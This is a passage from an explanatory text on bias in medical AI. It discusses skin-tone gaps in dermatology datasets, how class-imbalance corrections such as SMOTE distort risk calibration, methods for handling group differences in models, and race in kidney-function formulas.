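Most developers cannot check whether their collection matches these proportions, because the images have no skin-tone labels. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2024) identified 54 public collections and found that 35% recorded patients' ages but only three recorded skin type. All three used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest) to type VI (the darkest).

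| Collection | Images with a skin-type label | Images of the darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,012 | 635 of type VI (4.0%) |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 1,494 | 1 of type VI (0.07%) |
| Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) | 656 | 207 of types V and VI (32%) |

These shares are not directly comparable with the 48 in 10,000, because registries record race and image collections record skin type, and many Black Americans have skin lighter than type VI. Even so, one image among 1,494 is too few to test anything.

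The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), one of the largest collections for melanoma research, has more than 80,000 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, describe the images as mostly of skin types I to III, from European and Australian patients. The archive has no labels for race, ethnicity or skin colour, as Khalkhali and colleagues note, so researchers can't count how many images show darker skin.

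Geography affects both who appears in the images and who does the research. Of the 30 studies that Ivanovic and colleagues reviewed, 14 came from Europe, and none came only from Africa or Latin America. Two of the largest collections that Alipour and colleagues list, Asan (120,780 images) and XiangyaDerm (107,565), are East Asian. They include patients whom European collections lack, but neither records skin type, and they probably contain few images of very dark skin.

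An accurate sample of Australian melanomas could be a poor sample for a clinic in Atlanta or Lagos. An American collection has few melanomas from Black patients because the disease is rare in Black Americans, but that doesn't explain why developers collected so little data in other countries.

### Diseases that are not rare on dark skin

For a disease that is equally common in every group, a representative sample of 10,000 American cases would include about 1,200 Black patients, 25 times as many as a melanoma sample of the same size. Differences in melanoma risk can't justify including fewer Black patients with eczema or a fungal infection. If either disease were more common in Black people, the sample should include more than 1,200.

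Some harmless conditions are more common on dark skin. MDedge's guide for doctors, *Dx Across the Skin Color Spectrum*, discusses one of them, plantar hyperpigmentation, which causes dark patches on the soles. A representative set of images of these patches should therefore include a disproportionate number of Black patients.

Alipour and colleagues accept that the low incidence of skin cancer among people with dark skin is one reason image collections contain few pictures of dark skin. They also list unequal access to care, poor-quality photographs, and cameras and software that work less well for some groups. These other causes would affect pictures of eczema as much as pictures of cancer.

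The field's focus on melanoma probably makes the problem worse. Melanoma was the main subject of 18 of the 30 studies in the review by Ivanovic and colleagues, although inflammatory, infectious and autoimmune diseases make up most of a dermatologist's work. When researchers collect images at a melanoma clinic, even the harmless moles come mainly from people at high risk of melanoma, most of whom have light skin. Images of benign spots on dark skin are then scarce because of how patients were selected, although melanoma risk led to that selection.

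Researchers can collect images of common skin diseases in places where most patients have darker skin. Ivanovic and colleagues describe a test of Aysa, a consumer app, in a semi-urban part of India. Across 12 groups of skin disease, the app's first three suggestions included the correct one 86.1% of the time. Its sensitivity for malignant tumours was 10%, so a model that does well on common diseases may still fail to recognise cancer.

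### Palms, soles and nails

Melanoma also tends to occur in different places on people with dark skin. Acral melanoma grows on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. According to *In Vivo Reflectance Confocal Microscopy Applied to Acral Melanocytic Lesions*, it accounts for 1% to 7% of melanomas in white patients, up to 58% in Asian patients and 60% to 70% in Black patients. The usual risk factors, such as sun exposure and fair skin, do not apply to it.

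Applying these shares to the CDC rates gives between 0.2 and 1.7 acral melanomas a year per 100,000 white people, and 0.6 or 0.7 per 100,000 Black people. The ranges overlap, so there may be little or no difference in how common acral melanoma is. The thirtyfold gap comes from the melanomas that sunlight causes, so it is no reason to expect few Black patients in a collection of acral ones.

In the sample of 10,000, 29 to 34 of the 48 Black patients would have acral melanoma. The white patients are so numerous that between 94 and 661 of them would have it too. A model might therefore learn to recognise acral melanoma largely from white patients, if it looks the same in both groups.

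The signs of acral melanoma differ from those of other melanomas. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* explains that most general rules for reading dermatoscope images assume skin without the ridges of the palms and soles. On ridged skin, doctors check whether the pigment follows the ridges, which suggests melanoma, or the furrows between them, which suggests a harmless mole. HealthDay's *Dermoscopic Patterns Identified for Acral Lentiginous Melanoma* reports on a review of 41 studies in which the ridge pattern appeared in 79.6% of acral melanomas and 0.6% of acral moles, a likelihood ratio of 133.

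The ridge pattern is less informative on dark soles, because harmless pigmentation can produce it too. MDedge describes 165 Black patients with skin cancer at a New York cancer centre, 68% of whom had melanoma. The ridge pattern appeared in 75% of the melanomas, but in most cases the photographs also showed it on healthy skin around the tumour.

Suppose that 2% of the dark spots a doctor examines on soles are melanoma. The ridge pattern, with a likelihood ratio of 133, raises the risk of melanoma to 73%. If 20% (an invented figure) of harmless spots in a group of patients show the pattern, the ratio falls to 4 and the risk rises only to about 8%. This is a presentation difference in healthy skin, so a model can learn it only from images of healthy skin and harmless spots.

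Other cancers are harder to see on dark skin because there is less contrast. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Patterns of Basal Cell Carcinoma and Its Mimickers* reports that two useful signs of basal cell carcinoma, a translucent surface and fine visible blood vessels, are often less evident or absent on dark skin. The tumour also varies more in appearance, and doctors may mistake it for a non-cancerous disease. More images would help a model learn this variety, but would not help it detect a sign that the camera cannot capture.

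### Models tested on dark skin

In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues published the DDI collection, the first widely used test for this problem. Khalkhali and colleagues describe it as 656 images from 570 patients at Stanford's clinics, with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. Researchers can use it to compare performance on light and dark skin while controlling for age, sex and type of diagnosis, so a difference in disease rates should not explain a gap. Daneshjou and colleagues found that the algorithms of the time performed significantly worse on darker skin. That result is several years old, and DDI has only 207 images of dark skin, too few to measure a small gap.

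Mitre, Hosein and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatoscopic features and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence–based analysis*, studied harmless acral spots in Black patients at several centres. They tested the algorithm that won ISIC's 2020 competition, using a threshold intended to catch 95% of melanomas. Ivanovic and colleagues report the results and compare them with those from an earlier trial.

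| Patients and lesions | Specificity |
|---|---|
| Black patients, palms and soles | 4.3% |
| Black patients, backs of the hands and feet | 1.4% |
| Black patients, nails | 0% |
| Mostly white patients, lesions that doctors biopsied | 37.4% |

The last row comes from *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, which covered 603 lesions in 435 patients, 96% of them white. The algorithm's sensitivity was 96.8%. Its specificity was low, partly because the study included only lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to biopsy.

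At a specificity of 4.3%, the algorithm flags 957 of every 1,000 harmless spots as suspicious. If its sensitivity for acral melanoma in Black patients were exactly 95%, it would flag harmless spots slightly more often than melanomas, and the result would not help a doctor tell them apart.

Ivanovic and colleagues treat this as direct evidence of harm from unrepresentative training data. The study supports a narrower conclusion because its comparison changes both skin tone and body site, and the algorithm might also do badly on white patients' palms and nails. Testing it on harmless acral spots in white patients would help distinguish the two explanations. Mitre and colleagues tested only harmless spots, so their results don't establish whether the algorithm would score a melanoma higher still. If it would, a higher threshold for acral skin could solve much of the problem without retraining.

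The lower rate of melanoma in dark skin does not explain the algorithm's lower specificity there in the study, since rarity alone does not reduce specificity. A model that had learned the true difference in melanoma rates would lower its estimates for dark skin and raise fewer false alarms there. This algorithm apparently did the reverse, which suggests that it treated normal pigment as a sign of cancer.

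A small 2024 experiment, described by researchers in Fast Company Middle East, points in the same direction. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4 a picture of a harmless mole. When they digitally darkened the surrounding skin and left the mole unchanged, GPT-4 classified it as melanoma. A test of one mole on an outdated model proves little about current systems, but the method is good because only the skin tone changes.

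Developers can use the same kind of editing to make synthetic training images. Darkening the skin around a harmless mole, while keeping its label, could teach a model that dark skin does not make a mole malignant. Darkened melanomas are less useful, because darkening a photograph of a melanoma on a white patient's back does not show what one looks like on a Black patient's sole. Image generators can do more if they have been trained on other photographs of the missing patients, as the generator used by Ktena and colleagues was in the study described earlier. They cannot be relied on to reproduce the ridge patterns of a body site that rarely appears in their training images.

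### How the measure of skin tone changes the result

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight, which a photograph does not show, so anyone who uses it to label old images has to guess the type from colour. The Monk scale avoids this guess because it classifies skin by colour, but Khalkhali and colleagues show that the colours of neighbouring shades overlap considerably, and one person's skin can span several shades.

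The colour angle needs no human judgement. With L for lightness, from 0 to 100, and b for yellowness,

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b)

in degrees. Skin with a lightness of 60 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 34°, which the usual cutoffs call "intermediate" (28° to 41°). If poor lighting reduces the lightness in the photograph to 52, the angle drops to 8° and the same skin becomes "brown" (−30° to 10°). An angle from an instrument pressed against the skin is therefore much more reliable than one calculated from an ordinary photograph.

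Khalkhali and colleagues developed software to estimate Monk shades for ISIC's unlabelled images. It first removes the image's dark frame and then the lesion, since both would distort the estimate. It models the remaining skin as a mixture of colours and compares that mixture with the range of colours for each Monk shade. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ.

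Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two methods agree on the order of images, was 0.68 between the software and human labels. Ignoring ties, the software and the people agreed on which of two images showed darker skin about 84% of the time. That is good enough to estimate the mix of tones in a large archive but not to label a particular patient with confidence.

The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of scale. DDI combines types III and IV in one group of 241 images. If only types V and VI count as dark, 32% of its images show dark skin. If type IV also counts, the share could be anywhere from 32% to 68%, because the labels do not separate III from IV.

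Wrong skin-tone labels can also hide a real gap in performance. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% on light skin and 60% on dark skin, and a fifth of the cancer images labelled "dark" actually show light skin. The measured sensitivity for "dark" skin will be 66%, and the gap will look like 24 points or less instead of 30. A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence of equal performance unless the labels are accurate.

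### Whether low incidence justifies the skew

A developer could defend a collection with very few melanomas on dark skin by pointing out that it matches the patients. The defence is correct under the definitions used here if the target population is everyone in the United States with melanoma. In that case, the collection has no sampling bias, and adding more Black patients would make it less representative.

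Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, accept that melanoma is more common in white people and looks different on dark skin, but argue that neither fact justifies excluding patients with dark skin from the benefits of AI. They call the problem an example of "class imbalance", although the shortage they describe is a group imbalance. They also define bias more broadly than the statistical definition does, to include anything that leads an algorithm to produce unequal results.

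The two positions can both be right, because one is about how well the data describe patients and the other is about whom the model should help. Someone who accepts the registry figures still has to decide how well the model must work for the 48.

These figures could justify prioritizing either group. In the sample of 10,000, about 1,190 white patients and 16 Black patients would have a cancer that had already spread. A health service that wanted to prevent as many late diagnoses as possible would concentrate on white patients. But an individual Black patient is almost three times as likely to be diagnosed late, and so may gain more from a model that works. Counting deaths also changes the comparison, because Black patients account for 48 in 10,000 diagnoses but about 145 in 10,000 deaths in the CDC figures.

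Developers can usually add images of dark skin without removing any others, and the main difficulty is finding them. Existing collections already depart from true disease rates, so a few hundred extra patients would not spoil them. Ivanovic and colleagues report that melanoma makes up 2% to 5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess but 30% to 50% of most test sets. Researchers who accept that departure to get a better test have little reason to refuse a much smaller one to include more patients with dark skin.

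The rarity of melanoma also strengthens the case for collecting images of harmless spots on dark skin. Suppose 10,000 Black patients show a doctor a spot on the sole, and five of them have melanoma (again an invented figure). A model with a specificity of 4.3% would raise about 9,570 false alarms, compared with about 6,260 at the 37.4% specificity from the mostly white trial. A missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so developers should not reduce false alarms by missing cancers. But images of harmless pigment could teach a model to recognise it, and any clinic with many Black patients could supply them because the condition is common.

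## Correcting the imbalance and what each correction does

Collecting data from more patients adds missing information, but it takes time and money, so developers often try to correct an imbalance with the records they already have. Some change the proportions of sick and healthy patients in the training data. Others adjust a finished model's predictions group by group, or decide whether to include a patient's group in the model's inputs. All of these methods change the model's risk estimates for patients. Whether the new estimates are better depends largely on whether the imbalance reflects a real difference in disease.

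### Balancing the sick and the healthy

Class resampling changes the training data so that sick and healthy patients are equally common. Developers usually do it because a model trained on a rare disease seldom predicts a risk above 50%, so it flags almost nobody when the threshold is 50%.

Three methods are common, as van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) explain in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. Random undersampling deletes healthy patients at random until they are as few as the sick ones. Random oversampling repeats randomly chosen sick patients until they are as many as the healthy ones. SMOTE, the method that Straw and colleagues used to create synthetic women, invents new sick patients instead of repeating old ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the method, write its rule as

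x(new) = x(i) + λ × (x(j) − x(i))

Here x(i) is the list of measurements for one sick patient. The computer finds the five other sick patients whose measurements are closest, then randomly picks one of them, x(j), and a number λ between 0 and 1. If the first patient is 60 with a blood pressure of 140, the second is 64 with a blood pressure of 160, and λ is 0.25, the new patient is 61 with a blood pressure of 145. The computer labels the new patient sick and repeats the procedure until the classes are the same size.

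The earlier example of 1,000 women, a quarter of them ill, shows what balancing does to a risk.

| Training data | Ill, with finding | Healthy, with finding | Risk with finding | Risk without finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 150 | 57% | 8% |
| 500 healthy women deleted | 200 | 50 | 80% | 20% |
| Each sick woman counted three times | 600 | 150 | 80% | 20% |

A model trained on either balanced dataset will estimate an 80% risk for a woman with the finding, although her actual risk is still 57%. The 80% figure was correct for men with the finding, since half of all the men had the disease.

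Balancing the classes across the whole clinic would not make the sexes equal, though. The clinic has 750 sick patients and 1,250 healthy ones, so balancing multiplies everyone's odds of disease by 5/3. The chance of disease rises from 80% to 87% for a man with the finding and from 57% to 69% for a woman with it, but his odds are still three times hers. To remove the prevalence difference by class resampling, developers would have to resample each group separately, which would remove a difference that may be real.

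### Restoring the risk or moving the threshold

The distortion is easy to reverse if the developer knows the true disease rate. Let p be the risk from the balanced model, π(train) the share of sick patients in the balanced data and π(true) their share in the target population. The corrected risk is

p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × s]

where r = π(true)/π(train) and s = (1 − π(true))/(1 − π(train)). For the women, r is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and s is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. A risk of 80% becomes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%. This is Bayes' rule again, with the true prior odds of 1/3 in place of the artificial prior odds of 1.

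The formula is exact only if resampling hasn't changed the distribution of findings among sick patients or among healthy patients. Deleting or repeating patients at random preserves both distributions on average. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction for models trained on randomly resampled data and tested it in simulations and on records from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

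A developer who wants to flag more women can lower the threshold instead of resampling. The balanced model triples the odds, so its threshold of 50%, or odds of 1, corresponds to true odds of 1/3, or a risk of 25%. A model trained on the original data with a threshold of 25% flags the same women, and its risk estimates are correct.

The 25% is the women's disease rate. Balancing the classes and keeping the 50% threshold has the same effect as setting the threshold at the prevalence, which doesn't depend on how much harm each kind of error does. The clinic in the example chose a 60% threshold because treating healthy patients harms them. If it applied that threshold to the balanced model, it would treat all 350 women with the finding, and the result would be −25 on the earlier scale of benefit and harm.

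### What the studies found

Some statisticians had already pointed out that resampling distorts probabilities, but the current debate in medicine largely began with van den Goorbergh and colleagues. They used the patient's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it to predict which ovarian tumours were cancerous in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had cancer. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but the balanced models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5. The formula above predicts a factor of 4.2, since 518 of the 2,695 women in the training data had cancer.

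With a risk threshold of 50%, the original model, trained on the unbalanced data, found only 31% of the cancers, at a specificity of 96%. Results like this lead developers to balance their data, but lowering the original model's threshold to 19% worked about as well. With either method, sensitivity was between 69% and 75% and specificity between 74% and 78%. At thresholds of 30% or more, the expected harm of unnecessary treatment from using the balanced models exceeded the benefit, so treating nobody would have been better.

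In the study's simulations, the distortion grew as the disease became rarer. When 1% of patients had the disease, the balanced models overestimated the odds at least ninetyfold, enough to turn a true risk of 1% into nearly 50%. With 2,500 patients and the same disease rate, undersampling also left only about 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, too few for ordinary logistic regression to fit 24 variables.

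All of this concerned logistic regression, a fairly rigid formula. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees. Two of the six have undersampling built in. Across 18 scenarios, the uncorrected models were on average calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones.

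When 2% of patients had the disease, however, balancing improved how well random forests and support vector machines ranked patients by risk, but it often damaged calibration in a way that shifting all the risks up or down afterwards could not repair. Random forests trained on duplicated patient records usually stayed well calibrated in the simulations, but not when Carriero and colleagues tried them on real intensive-care records.

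Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested resampling on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the mix of sick and healthy patients. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The table shows this pattern in three of the tasks, and its last column gives the approximate Brier score for predicting the average risk for every patient.

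| Task | Measure | Original | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE | Average risk for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| | Brier | 0.027 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.04 |
| Blocked coronary arteries | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| | Brier | 0.089 | 0.212 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.10 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
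| | Brier | 0.016 | 0.118 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

For coronary disease, every balanced model had about twice the Brier score of a model that gives every patient the same prediction. The balanced models still ranked patients well, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed the poor Brier scores.

Predicting low blood sugar was the only task in which balancing clearly improved the ranking. That dataset has 3.7 million blood-sugar readings, of which about 68,000 are low, so undersampling still left plenty of records. The original model was also poorly calibrated, with predictions that were far too extreme. Undersampling made them less extreme but inflated the average predicted risk. Undersampling and then recalibrating may be reasonable with a dataset this large.

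One of the ten datasets is a poor test. The "original" model for cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes already overestimated the odds about 27-fold, which suggests that its developers had balanced the classes in some other way. Excluding that dataset would probably make the harm look slightly larger.

### Whether SMOTE is an exception

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) is more favourable to SMOTE. Liu tested random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, only one of them medical, and measured the average gap between predicted and observed rates.

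| Training method | Average calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

SMOTE did little harm here, and Platt scaling corrected it. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve that maps the model's scores to the disease rates observed in patients kept out of training. The prior-shift formula did not work as a substitute. In boosted trees, it raised the gap from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu suggests the formula failed because it assumes that only the number of sick patients changes, while SMOTE also changes their findings.

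The harm is much smaller than in logistic regression, probably because fully grown trees can isolate each repeated or synthetic patient in a small region of the data and leave predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. A logistic formula has to shift everyone's predicted risk at once. This would also explain the well-calibrated random forests in the simulations by Carriero and colleagues.

The table supports SMOTE less than it appears to. The recalibrated SMOTE model has a slightly lower AUROC than the model trained on the original data, so recalibration erased all of SMOTE's gain in ranking. Liu also did not recalibrate the model trained on the original data. Doing so might have reduced its gap just as much, in which case SMOTE would have contributed nothing.

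Undersampling did the most harm on a dataset with 70 negative cases for each positive one, where the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 records, because a control model trained on an equally small sample did just as badly. But the control sample was also balanced to the same artificial disease rate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of balancing.

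The best evidence for oversampling comes from a benchmark by Kovács, which Intharah and colleagues describe. On 104 datasets, SMOTE produced large gains in average AUROC, from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. But the benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles or a tuned threshold. When Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and boosted trees, SMOTE made no clear difference to AUROC, and a threshold chosen from the training data beat SMOTE on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity.

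None of the 71 resampling studies examined in an audit had measured calibration. In 68 of the 69 that proposed a new method, the researchers concluded that their own was the best overall.

Some resampling resembles good teaching. Medical schools show students more rare diseases than they will meet in practice, and new doctors are known for diagnosing them too often, as the blog post *Class imbalance* points out. Students need to see enough cases to recognise a disease, and must then learn how rare it is. For a model, the prior-shift formula handles the second step by adjusting predicted probabilities to match how common the disease actually is. The comparison is limited because oversampling repeats patients the model has already seen instead of adding new ones, as a teacher would.

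### Giving every group the same disease rate

Developers can apply the same formula to one group at a time. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, used this idea on a well-known fault in models that detect collapsed lungs. Doctors treat many patients with the condition by inserting a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

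Suppose that 75% of training patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without one. The prior odds of a collapsed lung are then 3 with a drain and 1/3 without. A sick, untreated patient with no drain might have an X-ray with moderate signs of the disease and a likelihood ratio of 2, which gives odds of 2/3 and a risk of 40%. A patient whose lung has healed but who still has the drain might have a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which gives odds of 3/2 and a risk of 60%, higher than the sick patient's. If a developer resets both groups to a disease rate of 50%, the prior odds are 1 for everyone, and the risk becomes 67% for the sick patient and 33% for the healed one.

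Kina and Petersen trained a network on X-rays in which three-quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. They tested it separately on images where the drain was a helpful clue (sick patients with a drain, healthy patients without) and on images where it was misleading.

| Test images | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC after resetting |
|---|---|---|
| Drain is a helpful clue | 0.995 | 0.73 |
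| Drain is a misleading clue | 0.23 | 0.73 |

An AUROC of 0.23 means the network usually ranked the healthy patient above the sick one, which is much worse than guessing. After resetting, the network worked equally well for patients with and without a drain. Resetting changed only the final scores, so the network must have already learned something about the lung itself, which the drain had been overriding.

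The test set had only 100 images, so either score of 0.73 could easily be off by several points. The adjustment also requires a record of whether each new patient has a drain, because it differs between patients with and without one.

Despite this gain, the correction would lower the overall AUROC by about 0.12 if the hospital's patients had the same mix as the training data, with a drain in a quarter of the healthy patients. In that mix, the drain is a helpful clue in 9 of every 16 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient and misleading in only 1. In the other 6, both patients have a drain or neither does, so their order would not change. The loss is acceptable because that part of the score came from recognizing patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Patients have no drain before treatment, when the prediction could help.

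A difference caused by hormones or pigment does not disappear in this way. If the clinic reset men and women to their overall disease rate of 37.5%, the model would give everyone with the finding a risk of 71%, the same wrong figure that the earlier model gave without data on sex. This model has each patient's sex but uses it to remove correct information.

Kina and Petersen suggest that equal starting rates may also be a better aim than ordinary calibration in fairness work, and leave the question to future research. The case for equal starting rates is weak when the difference in disease between groups is real. They can bring error rates closer together, but a doctor who acts on the resulting risks will overtreat one group and undertreat the other.

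### Supplying the group or training separate models

The most direct way to handle a real difference is to give the model the patient's group as an input. The model can then learn a different starting risk for each group and, if its formula allows, let the effect of each measurement differ between groups. Training a separate model for each group goes further, but each model then has fewer patients to learn from because the groups share nothing.

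In *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, Kerr, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested separate models for men and women with this condition, a swelling of the body's main artery that may burst. Aneurysms are more common in men, but women's burst three to four times as often. The models used data from 378 men and 159 women to predict whether an aneurysm would stay stable or would need repair or burst. The researchers split the patients into training and test sets in five different ways, and the table gives the averages over the five splits.

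| Patients | Measure | One model for both sexes | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| | Accuracy | 86% | 82% |
| Men | AUROC | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | Accuracy | 72% | 73% |

The separate models had a higher AUROC for both sexes, but accuracy fell for women and hardly changed for men. Each test of the women's model used 31 women, about seven of whom had an unstable aneurysm. An AUROC from so few patients has a typical error of about nine points, which is more than the difference between the two models. The separate and shared models were also tested on different sets of women.

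The shared model did not use sex as a predictor, so the study cannot show that separate models are better than a single model that does. Kerr and colleagues also used an algorithm with built-in undersampling. This kind of undersampling led to overestimated risk in the simulations described above, but they did not report calibration.

The labels are also a problem, because most of the "unstable" aneurysms had not burst but had been surgically repaired. Guidelines recommend repair at a diameter of 5.0 centimetres in women and 5.5 in men, so a separate model for women could improve its score just by learning the lower threshold for repair. The study is a reason to try models that take sex into account, but not yet to prefer separate models for women and men.

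Separate formulas for women and men look safer when they are based on larger studies. The heart-risk equations tested in UK Biobank use different coefficients for each sex and ranked women by risk at least as accurately as they ranked men, but they were fitted to data from thousands of affected women.

### How a model infers the group

Leaving the group out of the inputs does not guarantee that the model is unaware of it. For an image x, Jones and Glocker split the model's prediction into parts:

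P(disease | x) = P(disease | x, man) × P(man | x) + P(disease | x, woman) × P(woman | x)

A good model averages the risks for men and women, weighted by the probability of each sex given the image. If a finding means a risk of 80% in men and 57% in women, and the image is 95% likely to show a woman, the prediction is 58%, close to the 57% it would be if the patient's sex had been entered as female. If the image reveals nothing about sex, the prediction in the running example is 71%.

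Jones and Glocker call the ease of identifying the group "subgroup separability" and measured it by training networks to do so.

| Images | Group to identify | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin lesions | Under 60, or 60 and over | 0.80 |
| Skin conditions | Lighter or darker skin | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays | Under 60, or 60 and over | 0.92–0.93 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-White | 0.94–0.95 |
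| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.98–0.99 |

Deleting the sex column therefore has little effect with chest X-rays. It matters much more with skin lesions, and a developer who wants the model to reflect the higher rate of melanoma in men should supply the patient's sex. Skin tone is hard to hide in a photograph of skin, and lighting and inconsistent labels are probably part of the reason the figure is 0.89 rather than 1.

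### Removing the group from the model

Some developers train the model so that its internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes its decision, contains no information about the patient's group. A common technique trains a second network to predict the group from these numbers, and adjusts the model until the second network does no better than chance.

Jones and colleagues proved that removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless if the new patients resemble the training patients. They call removal effective if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the remaining numbers predict the disease in new patients as well as the full image does.

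Ordinary training keeps a feature only if it helps to predict the label, so any group information there is to remove must have been useful in the training data. Removing it does no harm only if it is useless in the test data, which can happen only if the test data follow a different pattern from the training data.

The proof assumes an ideal model with unlimited data. A model trained on few records may keep group information by accident, and removing it could help a little. But the result explains why several large comparisons that drew test and training patients from the same source found no consistent benefit from these methods. Removal makes sense when a developer has reason to think that a link in the training data will be absent in use, as with the chest drain, but not when the link comes from the patients' bodies, because it will still be there when the model is used.

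Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, show that removal can also create new errors. If a model's numbers look the same for men and women overall, it must flag the same share q of each. A group with disease rate π then has an error rate of at least the distance between q and π, because the number of flags does not match the number of sick patients. Adding the two groups together gives

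error rate in men + error rate in women ≥ |π(men) − π(women)|

If a correction makes a model diagnose a disease equally often in two groups whose true rates are 50% and 25%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 25 percentage points, however good the X-ray or blood test is. All of these errors may fall on one group.

The team tested this on chest X-rays. They removed half the images of sick women to widen the difference in disease rates between the sexes, then trained models to detect enlarged hearts and fluid in the lungs. They then compared how far predicted risk was from the observed rate in each sex.

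| Condition | Method | AUROC | Difference in calibration error between the sexes | Difference in error rates between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | Ordinary training | 0.84 | 1 point | 10 points |
| | Sex removed | 0.83 | 10 points | 5 points |
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary training | 0.85 | 1 point | 9 points |
| | Sex removed | 0.84 | 7 points | 5 points |

With ordinary training, the model was almost equally well calibrated for both sexes, but removing information about sex undid this. Removal also shrank the differences in error rates, so a developer who checked only those would have called it a success. On census data about occupations, removal was plainly harmful, lowering AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widening the difference in error rates from 5 points to 31.

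Parikh and colleagues also tried a milder version, which makes the numbers look alike only among sick patients and, separately, among healthy ones. It allows the groups to have different disease rates. In the X-rays, it reduced the differences in error rates to 1 or 2 points with the same AUROC as full removal, but left calibration differences of 5 and 7 points. If sick women tend to have a milder form of the disease than sick men, this version also removes that difference from the numbers the model uses.

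None of the methods removed all the information about sex. A new network could still identify sex from the X-ray models' numbers with an AUROC of about 0.6, so removing it completely may reduce performance more than these results show. The difference in disease rates was also partly artificial. But the direction of the result follows from the mathematics and would be the same for any real difference.

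### Race in clinical formulas

Doctors have argued for years about whether to remove race from formulas they use every day. The best-known case is the formula for kidney function. Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. A high level suggests that the kidneys are filtering slowly, but people who produce more creatinine also have higher levels. The standard American formula of 2009 estimates the filtration rate from creatinine, age, sex and race, and multiplies the result by 1.159 for Black patients.

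The multiplier came from data in the studies behind the formula, where Black participants had higher measured filtration on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Researchers often attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for that explanation was poor.

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula gives a filtration rate of 20.8 if he is Black and 17.9 if he is not. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis starts to gain time on the waiting list for a kidney once the rate is 20 or lower. With the same blood test result, the man therefore qualifies only if he is not Black.

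In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) argued that race is a poor stand-in for biology, that developers often gave weak reasons for including it in such formulas, and that many race adjustments steer care towards white patients. The heart-failure equation that Kumar and Rose describe fits this pattern, because it assigns Black patients a lower risk of death and so a weaker claim to extra care.

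The economist Charles Manski (2022), by contrast, argued in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* that if race improves a prediction, doctors who ignore it will make worse decisions for patients of every race, whatever the reason for the difference between groups. Underestimating kidney function can also do harm, because it may lead a doctor to withhold a drug, reduce its dose, or turn down a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney.

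In 2021, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published a new formula that does not use race in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The formula gives both men in the example a rate of 19.2, so both now qualify. The study also compared the formulas with direct measurements of filtration.

| Formula | Typical error, Black patients | Typical error, other patients |
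|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
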